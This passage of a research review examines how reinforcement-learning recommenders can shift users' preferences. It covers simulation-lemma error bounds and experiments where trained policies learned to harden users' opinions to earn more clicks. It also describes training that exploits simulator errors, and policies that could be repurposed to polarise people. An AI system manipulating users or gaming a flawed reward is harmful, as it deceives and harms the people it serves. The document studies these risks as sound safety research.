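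Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait brings more immediate reward but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A policy with a one-step horizon therefore shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

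They then compare eight possible objectives for users whose preferences change. One of them permits influence only if the user would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition, because the original Bob never wants conspiracy content and the converted Bob always does. The other objectives either allow influence that people would object to or rule out almost everything.

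### Myopic policies move users too

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping a policy myopic, so that it gains nothing from what users do later, is harder than it seems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away the people who are hard to predict.

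Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present in a problem from one that the learning method can detect. Myopic training normally hides the incentive to change users, but a small change in the training method can reveal it. They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, so a myopic learner should defect. But each defection lowers the next round's score by a point, so always cooperating averages 0 points per round and always defecting averages -0.5.

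Ordinary myopic learners, which are set to care only about the present, defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the resulting learners cooperated, especially when the population was large. Each learner was still myopic, but selection favoured those whose earlier moves had set up a good score. Even without this selection, a basic myopic method called Q-learning cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

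In a toy news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The designers assumed that showing an article increases interest in similar ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how suggestible real readers are, but it does show that the training method can affect how much users' interests change. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

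Platforms make a similar selection whenever staff compare several myopic systems and keep the one with the best results over some months. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeated retraining and tuning might favour manipulative long-term strategies in this way, even without reinforcement learning.

A myopic policy can also change users' opinions even when it has no incentive to do so. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example in which each user has an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1. The system shows an item at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the user's opinion a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the item's position. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at about 0.17 and 0.83 after ten items. The rule involves no planning or forecasting,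 but it still separates two users who almost agreed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) studies such drift more generally and derives conditions under which a user's interests become extreme.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same reply to proposals for myopic recommenders, citing simulations in which such systems had undesirable effects. A myopic policy shifts users' preferences without planning the direction, while a policy with a long horizon can give up clicks for weeks to shift them in a more profitable one.

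It is unclear how much of this applies to current feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms, including Facebook, had begun to use reinforcement learning, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe such methods as "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The incentive matters for the proposal either way, because the proposal relies on reinforcement learning with a reward that would probably still include engagement.

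### How small errors in a user model grow

Even a perfect reward is not enough if the simulator mispredicts people. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how far these mispredictions can shift a policy's expected return. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected return with real users from state $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its expected return in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Assume that the simulator calculates rewards correctly and that its one-step predictions are off by at most $\delta$ in total variation, which means that for every state and action, the probability it gives to any event at the next step is wrong by at most $\delta$.

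Each return is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected return from the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the current reward and leaves

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)V(s')$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated probabilities of the next state $s'$. Call the largest gap between the two returns, over all states, $\Delta$. The first sum is an average of gaps, so it is at most $\Delta$. In the second, the simulator has put at most $\delta$ of the probability in the wrong place, and each misplaced unit can matter by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

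$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon has more steps at which to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 99, while the maximum score is 100. So the bound does not rule out that a simulator could give a policy almost any score, even if its predictions are never off by more than one percentage point.

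Part of the problem is the bound itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets the simulator misplace a fresh $\delta$ of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100 per cent. They instead track how much of the simulated future still overlaps with the real one, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives a smaller bound,

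$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The following figures all assume $\delta = 0.01$.

| Discount factor | Maximum return | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 | 77% |

The last row uses the discount factor at which kale began to beat chocolate when satisfaction drifted a thousandth of the way per item. At horizons that long, even the better bound guarantees very little. For that bound to fall to 5 per cent of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0005.

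Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved without extra assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it. In a recommender version of that case, the simulated user stays for ever and yields one point per step, while the real user has a 1 per cent chance of leaving for good after each step. The discounted return is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality. This error would be easy to make, since a 1 per cent chance of leaving is small.

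Model error can be larger for a population than for a single user. If the reward is polarisation, the state includes everybody's opinion, and an error of 1 per cent for each of 100 independent users can become an error of up to 63 per cent for the group, which is too large to give a useful bound.

These are worst cases, and real errors may be much less harmful. Some may cancel out, and others may involve states that the policy rarely visits or differences that hardly affect the reward. The derivation shows how much the bound can fall when differences between states matter little. If no state is worth over 5 points more than any other, 5 can replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the second term, and the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ falls from 99 to about 5. This assumption would be reasonable if users soon recovered from what they had seen, but it is much less reasonable if feeds change people permanently,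 which is the possibility that makes the proposal worth considering.

### Why training finds the errors that flatter it

The simulation lemma concerns a fixed policy, but training chooses the policy by its simulated score, so it favours policies that the simulator overrates. If every candidate policy would score 50 with real users, and the simulator adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the best of five candidates will score about 56 in simulation on average, and the best of a thousand about 66. Both would still score 50 with real users, so searching more candidates only increases the overestimate.

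Reinforcement learning exploits errors in a user model more effectively than random search because each round builds on the last. For example, a user model might be fitted to logged data in which about one video in twenty debunks a conspiracy theory, and each of these videos seems to weaken belief a little. The data don't show what happens when someone sees fifty in a row. If the model extends the trend, it will predict that belief disappears. Training will then move towards feeds full of debunking, because each step in that direction raises the simulated score. But real viewers might get bored, or decide that the platform was trying to convert them.

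*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma that captures this. Its bound has one term for the model's error on its training data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Optimisation tends to increase the second term. A designer can keep it small by forbidding large departures, but this also rules out the unfamiliar policies that were a reason to build a simulator. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their learned user model has to predict histories that were not in its training data. They hope that data from many different past policies will help. This seems right, but if a platform's past policies all maximised engagement, they are less varied than their number suggests.

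Lobel and Parr note that the simulator's estimate may be too high for the policy it selects and too low for the policy that is actually best. The selected policy can therefore fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound for a single policy, or 99.5 points out of 100 in the running example.

User tampering and the exploitation of model error are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A better user model helps to prevent the exploitation of model error, which relies on false predictions, but it makes tampering easier, because a policy that tampers with users may rely on predicting accurately how they will change. Improving the simulator while leaving engagement as the reward may therefore produce a policy that manipulates users more effectively.

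### Steering from observed clicks

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers a way to rely less on a user model. A thermostat does not need an accurate simulation of the house, because it measures the temperature and corrects its mistakes. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* applies this idea to a social network. Each user $i$ has an opinion $x_i$ between -1 and 1, and the recommender chooses the position $p_i$, on the same scale, of the articles that the user sees. The aim is to minimise

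$$-\sum_i \Pr(\text{user } i \text{ clicks}) + \lambda\sum_i s(x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x = h(p,d)$$

Here $h(p,d)$ is the set of opinions people eventually settle on if the recommendations $p$ and outside influences $d$, such as television, stay fixed. The penalty $s$ is zero for moderate opinions and grows with the square of the distance beyond the cut-offs, which are -0.5 and 0.5 in the simulations. By this measure, a society with half its people at -0.5 and half at 0.5 has no polarisation.

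The controller adjusts $p$ in the direction that should lower the total. To find that direction, it estimates three things a platform cannot see. One neural network estimates opinions from click rates and the positions shown, and another estimates how likely users are to click. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, estimates how changing one person's recommendations affects that person's settled opinion and everyone else's. After each adjustment, the controller waits for opinions to settle and collects new clicks before adjusting again.

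The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- With fixed recommendations, opinions settle quickly on a single outcome, which changes smoothly when the recommendations do.
- The chance of a click varies smoothly with the user's opinion and the article's position.
- Click rates and positions reveal opinions to within a limited error.
- The noise in the estimates follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the errors in estimated opinions.
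- The recommendations vary enough to show who influences whom, if necessary because the controller adds random changes.

Under these conditions the recommendations end up, on average, close to a point where no small adjustment would help. How close depends on the estimation errors and the added randomness. A much better solution may exist elsewhere, and the theorem does not guarantee that the recommendations will reach it.

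The third assumption is hard to satisfy. Under one of the two clicking rules in the paper's simulations, a user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a neutral article whatever their opinion, so clicks on neutral articles give no information about that opinion. The method also needs opinion measurements to train its neural network before the controller starts, although it does not need them while it runs. Each of the 500 training and test trials held the recommendations fixed for 100 steps and then measured the users' opinions.

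The simulations had 15 users. Compared with a version that ignored the social network, the full controller reduced polarisation by about 9 per cent and raised engagement by about 1 per cent. Scale and time are both obstacles to using it on a real platform. Fifteen users have 225 possible influences on one another (counting each user's response to their own feed), while a million users have a trillion. The simulated runs allowed more than 400 adjustments, with a pause after each. Stray and colleagues estimate that users take at least three months to adapt to a changed recommender. If opinions took that long to settle, 400 adjustments would take at least a century. The analysis also assumes that outside influences stay fixed, but an election would change them.

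Online feedback optimisation also shares the main drawback of live tests, because mistakes affect real people, so it cannot fully replace testing in simulation.

De Pasquale and colleagues extend the control view to the whole platform, treating users, creators and the recommender as systems that respond to one another. In their example of drifting opinions, they also analyse a remedy that needs almost no model, in which the recommender shows a random item with some fixed probability. This stops opinions from running to the extremes, but in simulations with 100 users, engagement fell as the share of random items rose. They call the method crude and suggest requiring a minimum of different viewpoints in each ranking, while still choosing items that suit the user in other ways. The trade-off between preventing extreme opinions and keeping engagement high assumes that people engage most with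 what they agree with. As they acknowledge, people also engage with things that enrage them, so a policy tuned to the simpler assumption could misjudge the effect of showing opposing views.

Doing without any account of how users change can also go badly wrong, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, demonstrate. In their model the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find some elsewhere. If $c$ is the probability that the user accepts a recommendation and $q$ is the share of the user's other choices that are harmful, the platform maximises

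$$c - \lambda(1-c)q$$

When tastes are fixed, $q$ is fixed, and the expression rises with $c$. The best policy is therefore the one that gets the most clicks, so a platform could add a penalty $\lambda$ of any size for harm to its objective without changing the feed.

When users' tastes move towards what they consume, $q$ depends on the policy and the penalty begins to matter. Chee and colleagues prove that the intuitive approach of finding the best policy for current tastes, letting tastes settle, and repeating can give arbitrarily bad results, because each round treats tastes as fixed and so ignores the penalty. Ordinary retraining on recent behaviour looks worryingly similar. Their alternative calculates how each change in the policy would alter the tastes users settle on, and accounts for this from the start.

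Chee and colleagues tested their method with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. For science fiction, the probability of a harmful choice was 3.7 per cent with their method and 5.5 per cent with the repeated approach, and users also accepted more recommendations with their method. For fantasy films, there was almost no difference. The users' initial tastes came from the ratings, but Chee and colleagues wrote the rule for how those tastes changed, and their method used the same rule to choose recommendations. The comparison therefore shows the value of planning for changes in taste when the model of those changes is exactly right.

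## Training experiments with hand-written user models

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to influence users by trial and error, without information about how they change. In the experiments below, researchers wrote a rule for how users change, hid it from the policy and observed what the policy learned. The results show which behaviour a reward encourages if the rule is true, but not whether the rule is true, and they vary greatly from one rule to another.

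### Hardening users to earn clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans built one of the simplest of these simulators. Each user consists of three numbers, the chances of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing item. The strong-left user starts at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the moderate-left user at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, and the centrist at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones. The recommender shows 30 items, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. Its only inputs are how many items of each type it has shown and how many of those the user clicked.

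According to the appendix, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulator multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor. In the runs, this factor lies between 1.01 and 1.10 and averages 1.055. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way. The effect is the same whether or not the user clicks, and it never fades. Centrist items and items from the user's own side have no effect, and the centrist user never changes. The appendix caps the chance at 1, but the runs used a cap of 0.75 because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side.

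They took the idea from a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They call their version a significant simplification.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained with basic Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. Large platforms would more likely use a version with neural networks. They chose the basic method because it provably converges on the best policy, so the experiment would show whether that policy involves tampering. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each user.

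With the four partisan users, the policy worked in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of a run, it tested the user's reactions, showing left-wing users left-wing and centrist items. For the next quarter, it mostly showed items from the opposing side, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half, it mostly showed items from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. The centrist user got a mixture that roughly matched their original tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the policy had learned which users it could influence. That seems right, though the centrist was an exception as a direct result of the rule they wrote.

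The policy treated four new users with different starting tastes in the same way, which shows that it had not merely memorised the five training users. But the new users hardened by the same rule, so the test could not show what the policy would do to people who react differently.

### What the plan is worth

The strong-left user shows why the plan pays. Thirty left-wing items produce $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ expected clicks. Suppose the policy instead shows $n$ right-wing items first and left-wing items for the rest of the run. If hardening proceeds at its average rate, the expected number of clicks is

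$$C(n) = 0.1n + (30-n)\,\min(0.75,\; 0.4 \times 1.055^n)$$

| Right-wing items shown first | Chance of clicking a left-wing item afterwards | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 12.1 |

Once the user is at the cap, the total is $0.1n + 0.75(30-n)$, which exceeds 12 when $n$ is at most 16. At 5.5 per cent per item, the user reaches the cap after 12 items, well within that limit. The best plan stops just short of the cap, at 11 items, and earns 23 per cent more clicks than an honest feed. The choice between the two caps makes little difference, since with a cap of 1 the best plan has 14 right-wing items and earns 14.9 clicks.

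Manipulation increases clicks by an even larger percentage for the moderate-left user. An honest feed gets 9 clicks, while 14 right-wing items followed by 16 left-wing ones get about 11.6, or 28 per cent more. By the end of that sequence, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items has more than doubled.

These figures assume that the policy can identify the user from the start. The real policy had to learn this during the run, which used up much of the gain. As a rough estimate, a policy that splits the first quarter of the run evenly between left-wing and centrist items, then shows right-wing items for a quarter and left-wing items for the remaining half, would get about 11.6 clicks from the strong-left user. Without the right-wing phase it would get about 10.9, so tampering adds less than one click in a run of 30. Training still converged on the tampering policy every time Kasirzadeh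 and Evans repeated it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that a simple baseline, which picked items at random for the first ten steps and then kept to whichever side had done best, earned similar rewards. They conclude that training produced an unsafe policy although safer ones were available for about the same reward. The baseline is not entirely safe, however, because about a third of its random items come from the opposing side, enough to raise the strong-left user's chance from 0.40 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it may polarise users a little by chance.

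The length of the run matters more than any of this. Over 30 items, tampering with the strong-left user is worthwhile only if each opposing item hardens the user by at least 2.6 per cent, but over 300 items a quarter of one per cent is enough. Real users see thousands of items, so even a tiny effect could make tampering worthwhile if it lasts. In this simulator the effect is permanent, which is probably the least realistic part of the rule.

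### Adding a penalty

The obvious remedy is to penalise polarisation by making the reward clicks minus $\lambda$ times the rise in the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items, measured at the end of the run. The plan with 11 right-wing items gains 2.8 clicks and raises that chance by 0.32, so it stops beating the honest feed when $\lambda$ reaches about 8.7.

A penalty just large enough to rule out the original plan still leaves shorter versions of it worthwhile. With $\lambda = 10$, the best policy shows five right-wing items instead of eleven, and it shows none only when $\lambda$ exceeds 15.4.

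The necessary penalty also grows with the length of the run. It is about $h - 14.6$ for a run of $h$ items, or 15.4 for 30 items and 285 for 300. A weight that works in a short simulation would therefore be much too small for people who use the platform for longer. Applying the penalty after every item solves this problem. With a weight of 1, the penalty cancels the extra clicks that come from hardening, so showing an opposing item only loses the clicks that a left-wing one would have received.

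All these penalties count more clicking on one side as polarisation. In this simulator that is true by definition, because the users have no opinions apart from their clicking habits, but real users might click more on one side without becoming more polarised.

### The same algorithm with three rewards

A master's thesis by Matthew Sparr, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, takes up the same problem with users who do have opinions, on a scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right). If $d$ is the item's position minus the user's opinion, the opinion moves in proportion to

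$$d(1-d^2)$$

Items less than 1 away from a user's opinion attract the user, and items further away repel them. A user at 0.3 who sees an item at 0.5 moves slightly to the right. An item at -0.9 pushes the same user to the right almost three times as far. Opinions move more once a user has clicked a lot, which represents growing trust in the platform. They move less near the extremes. Users click mostly on items close to their opinion, and they may leave if the recommendations are poor for too long.

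The policy chose among seven categories, from far left to far right, and its only input was its last 100 recommendations and the clicks on them. Sparr trained three versions with the same deep Q-learning algorithm and changed only which clicks earned a point. The comparisons were two untrained recommenders, one random and one that followed a simple rule. Sparr tested all five on the same 1,000 simulated users for up to 500 steps.

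| Recommender | Clicks that earned a point | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (untrained) | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule: explore, then repeat the favourite category | (untrained) | 61% | 20% |
| Trained for clicks | All | 60% | 15% |
| Trained to polarise | Far left and far right | 59% | 18% |
| Trained to depolarise | Lean left, centre and lean right | 51% | 23% |

The polarising version moved opinions to about -0.8 and 0.8. It first showed moderate users items they liked, which built up trust, and then switched to extreme items. It also showed far-left items to some lean-right users, which under Sparr's rule drives them further right. It failed mainly with users in the centre, nearly half of whom left before it could move them.

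The depolarising version worked more gradually. It showed far-right users ordinary right-wing items until they were likely to click on lean-right ones, and did the equivalent for far-left users. It was still least successful with users at the extremes. Sparr suggests that depolarising was harder because repulsion only helps when the goal is to push people outwards.

Losing users can distort the results of such experiments. If centrists leave, the remaining users are more polarised even if nobody has changed their mind. A policy could also improve a polarisation score by driving away users with extreme views. A reward based on opinions should therefore keep counting people after they leave.

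The version trained for clicks is the most informative one to compare with Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy, which had the same aim. Sparr's rule also lets opposing views harden opinions, yet this version did not drive users to the extremes. Opinions gathered near -0.5 and 0.25, close to the two peaks Sparr had started with, and fewer users held extreme views at the end. The likely reason is that the two simulators model clicks differently. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the item and the user's opinion, so an extremist shown extreme items clicks no more than a moderate shown moderate ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users click more as their opinions harden, so a policy can get more clicks by hardening them. Whether training for clicks polarises people therefore depends on assumptions about how they click as well as how their opinions change.

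### Depolarising in small steps

The clearest success at reducing polarisation comes from Chochlakis's (2025) thesis at the Technical University of Crete, *Using Recommendations to Reduce Opinion Polarization in Social Networks*. It simulates 50 users in two camps, with opinions around -0.5 and 0.5, who mostly follow people who agree with them. At each step the recommender shows one randomly chosen user a post by another user. If the reader follows the author and their opinions are within 0.5 of each other, the reader's opinion moves most of the way to the author's. Otherwise the reader ignores the post. For example, a user at 0.6 who sees a post from someone they follow at 0.3 moves to 0.345.

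The policy receives a reward whenever an opinion moves closer to zero and a small penalty for each ignored post. It wins if the average distance from zero falls below 0.25. It loses if a gap of more than 0.5 opens between two groups, because the groups can then no longer influence each other.

Planning ahead helps because of that second condition. A policy that always takes the largest immediate improvement may pull most of a camp towards the centre and leave a few people behind. If everyone else has moved below 0.1 and one user is still at 0.65, no post can reach that user any more. A better policy first uses the people in between to draw in those further out, and then moves the people in between too.

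Chochlakis trained deep Q-learning policies on ten such networks and tested each policy 1,000 times on its own network. Myopic policies won about 80 per cent of the runs, but only 55 per cent on the hardest network. Policies with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 won about 97 per cent. Those with a discount factor of 0.9 took 129 steps on average to win, about as many as the myopic policies, while those with 0.99 took about 172. Myopic policies also did worst on networks of 100 users.

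The ability to plan, which led Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy to polarise its users, here helped a policy bring people's opinions closer together. But the task was easier than a real one in several ways. The policy had access to everybody's exact opinion. Its reward didn't depend on engagement, apart from a small penalty for ignored posts, so the experiment doesn't show how much engagement a platform would lose by depolarising its users. And opposing views could never backfire, because people who disagreed strongly ignored each other.

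### Rewarding cooperation

Users in Carvalho's toy society either cooperate or cheat, and they copy successful neighbours but have no opinions. The recommender gives them new neighbours to replace those who cheat. When two cooperators meet, each earns 1 point, while two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

With 10 users, the trained policies beat every simple rule that Carvalho tried, on both the number of cooperators and the number of replacements, which stood in for engagement. With 100, the policy trained for cooperation only matched the best simple rule. With 500, the best policy for cooperation was one that Carvalho had trained on 100 users, and it beat all the simple rules, including always recommending a cooperator. A policy trained in a small society can therefore work in a larger one, at least when the larger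 society follows the same rules.

Engagement policies left few cooperators in networks of every size except 30 users, where about half the population ended up cooperating. They were also harder to train. Carvalho suspects this is because the policy receives information about who is cooperating throughout a run, but receives the number of replacements only at the end.

Surprisingly, one of the simple rules, which introduced cooperators to cooperators and cheats to cheats, led to less cooperation than choosing people at random. Carvalho's untested explanation is that the two groups separated, so cheats had fewer cooperators to copy.

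Carvalho then had recommenders compete for 1,000 users, each of whom could switch to the recommender of a more successful neighbour. The trained policies took too much computation to run at this scale, so Carvalho replaced them with simple rules. The cooperation recommender proposed random cooperators, and the engagement recommender proposed random users. Under a third, "local" rule, users chose among the neighbours of the person they were replacing.

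| Recommenders at the start | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|
| Local rule only | 0% |
| Engagement only | 6% |
| Cooperation only | 52% |
| 10% engagement, 90% local | 0% |
| 10% cooperation, 90% local | 36% |
| 10% cooperation, 90% engagement | 47% |

The cooperation recommender's share of the population grew from a tenth to more than half in both of its contests, while the engagement recommender's share shrank slightly in its own. Carvalho sees this as a sign that competition could protect people from badly aligned recommenders.

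The result is encouraging but relies on generous assumptions. Users can see which neighbours are doing well, and they can change recommender without losing anything. On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether a friend is happier because of their feed, and leaving usually means leaving friends behind. The recommenders also follow fixed rules, so they can't change their behaviour once they become popular. Carvalho warns that a trained recommender might learn to treat users well until most had adopted it, then exploit them.

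### Splitting the recommender in two

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose separating long-term planning from engagement. One part of the system would predict what the user wants without using reinforcement learning, while other parts, trained by reinforcement learning, would represent the interests of content creators or society. Training would then not reward the engagement part for changing the user to increase later engagement. It would still reward the parts that represent society for changing users, so the proposal limits which parts of the system may steer users and for what purpose but does not prevent steering.

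*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of dividing a recommender into two modules, aimed at compulsive use. One module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user stays away from content and loses one when a session goes on too long. Both are bandits, simple learners that track which choices have recently earned points and do not plan ahead.

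Their simulated users are more elaborate than the recommender. Each has a habitual system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, and a planning system, which considers consequences. A parameter $\beta$ sets the balance:

$$Q = \beta\, Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}$$

Here $Q$ is the value the user attaches to an action. Short sessions have a fixed chance of turning into long ones, and long ones can have harmful after-effects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user.

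When both modules pursued engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly became addicted, while users who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform. Replacing one module with the restraining one reduced addiction, but many users then left. Results improved when the engagement module learned more slowly, which gave the restraining module time to adapt. In the best version, both modules learned from every interaction. Livella and colleagues report that this version substantially reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, although some users remained addicted under difficult conditions. Their short paper gives no figures for the size of these effects.

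The design has a practical advantage over rewards based on opinion, because a platform can measure session length directly. Its main weakness is that the harm from long sessions is built into the simulator. The experiment shows that a restraining module can help people harmed by long sessions, but it doesn't measure how many real users are harmed this way.

### Who else could use it

Training a policy to reduce polarisation means building a system that changes people's opinions, and somebody could use it for another purpose. In Sparr's thesis, for example, the polarising and depolarising policies had the same algorithm, simulated users and information, and differed only in which of seven categories earned a point for a click. The polarising policy also kept more clicks and users. Its click rate was one percentage point lower than that of the policy trained for clicks, and its share of users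 lost was three points higher. For the depolarising policy, the differences were nine and eight points.

Someone can steer users without owning the platform. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, simulated a recommender that connects people with similar opinions, whose opinions then move towards the average of their connections' opinions. They added two outside accounts and used reinforcement learning to choose what opinions those accounts should express. The accounts had to lead eight users, whose starting opinions came from Yelp ratings, to a chosen target within 20 steps. The users converged on the target with an average deviation of 0.09 or 0.11, depending on how the recommender measured similarity, on a scale where each opinion runs from 0 to 1.

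That result is weaker evidence for the power of reinforcement learning than it seems. The recommender's threshold was so loose that it connected almost everybody, so two accounts out of ten with fixed opinions will draw the others to their position whatever algorithm controls them. If each user takes a plain average of all ten opinions, the group moves a fifth of the remaining distance to the accounts' position at every step, and after 20 steps only about 1 per cent of the original distance remains. Chen and colleagues also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which came fairly close, with deviations of 0.14 and 0.16, and needed about a tenth as many iterations.

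The objection becomes more serious as simulators become more accurate, and the proposal needs accurate ones. The simulators described here are too crude to help anyone manipulate real people. But a platform with an accurate simulator would have a tested model of how feeds change opinions, and a new owner or a government could use it to train a policy with the opposite aim.

Sparr expects simulations to become nearly perfect eventually, as models of opinion improve and companies collect more data. Sparr therefore calls for research on how to detect and limit deliberate manipulation. Inspectors would need to see the reward as well as the algorithm and the data, because only the reward differed in Sparr's experiment.

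### If opposing views moderate people

Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that items opposing a user's views harden those views, Chochlakis assumes that they attract the user or have no effect, and Sparr assumes that the effect depends on the distance between the item and the user's views. A designer has to put some rule in the simulator, but the evidence these researchers cite does not settle which is right. Sparr contrasts the study by Bail and colleagues with a 2021 experiment by Levy, which gave people an incentive to like partisan news outlets on Facebook and found that exposure to opposing views reduced affective polarisation. Sparr points out that both findings could be right, because Bail and colleagues looked at opinions on issues and Levy looked at feelings towards the other side.

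The strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator shows how much depends on the choice. One can change only how a right-wing item affects this user's chance of clicking on left-wing items, which starts at 0.40, and keep everything else the same.

| Effect of each right-wing item | Feed with the most clicks | Chance at the end | Feed that lowers the chance most | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
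| Multiplies the chance by 1.055 | 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 0.72 | No feed lowers it | 0.40 |
| None | 30 left-wing | 0.40 | No feed lowers it | 0.40 |
| Divides the chance by 1.055 | 30 left-wing | 0.40 | 30 right-wing | 0.08 |

If opposing items moderate people, the kind of tampering found by Kasirzadeh and Evans no longer gains extra clicks, and a policy trained for clicks shows the user only left-wing items. This filter bubble does no further harm in this simulator because items from the user's own side have no effect. If each of those items also hardened the user's views by 5.5 per cent, the same feed would take the user to the cap, and even a myopic policy would choose that feed.

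A policy trained under the wrong rule can do very badly. Suppose a platform trains a policy for clicks on simulated users who harden, then deploys it on people who moderate. The plan with 11 right-wing items is predicted to get 14.8 clicks but gets 5.3, less than half of what an honest feed would get. The opposite mistake is worse for society. A policy trained to depolarise people who moderate would show the user 30 right-wing items. If real people hardened instead, they would reach the cap after 12 items, even though the simulator would have reported almost complete success.

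More training would not correct either mistake, and testing on new users from the same simulator would not reveal it, because every simulated user follows the simulator's rule. Designers can partly protect themselves by testing each policy under several rules and preferring one that does no harm under any of them. Showing partisans items slightly closer to the centre than their own views is a good candidate. It moderates users' opinions in Sparr's and Chochlakis's simulators, while in Kasirzadeh and Evans's it reduces clicks but has no effect on opinions. Such a test covers only the rules that somebody has thought of, and real users may follow none of them.

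## User models learned from platform records

Researchers can use logged data to estimate how people react to a feed, instead of writing a rule for it themselves. Large platforms have billions of records of what they showed users and what those users did next, so a model fitted to these records is based on real behaviour. But the logs contain far more information about users' next clicks than about their opinions a year later, so designers still have to make assumptions about how opinions change.

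### Learned clicks and hand-set patience

Fitting a user model is mostly a prediction problem. Each record contains a user's history, an item and a response. The model takes the history and the item and outputs a probability $p$ that the user clicks. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\big[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.9 for an item that the user skips costs 2.3, while predicting 0.5 costs only 0.7, so the model learns to be confident only where the records justify it. The fitted model can then play the part of a user. It clicks on a new policy's item with probability $p$, and the response becomes part of the history behind its next prediction.

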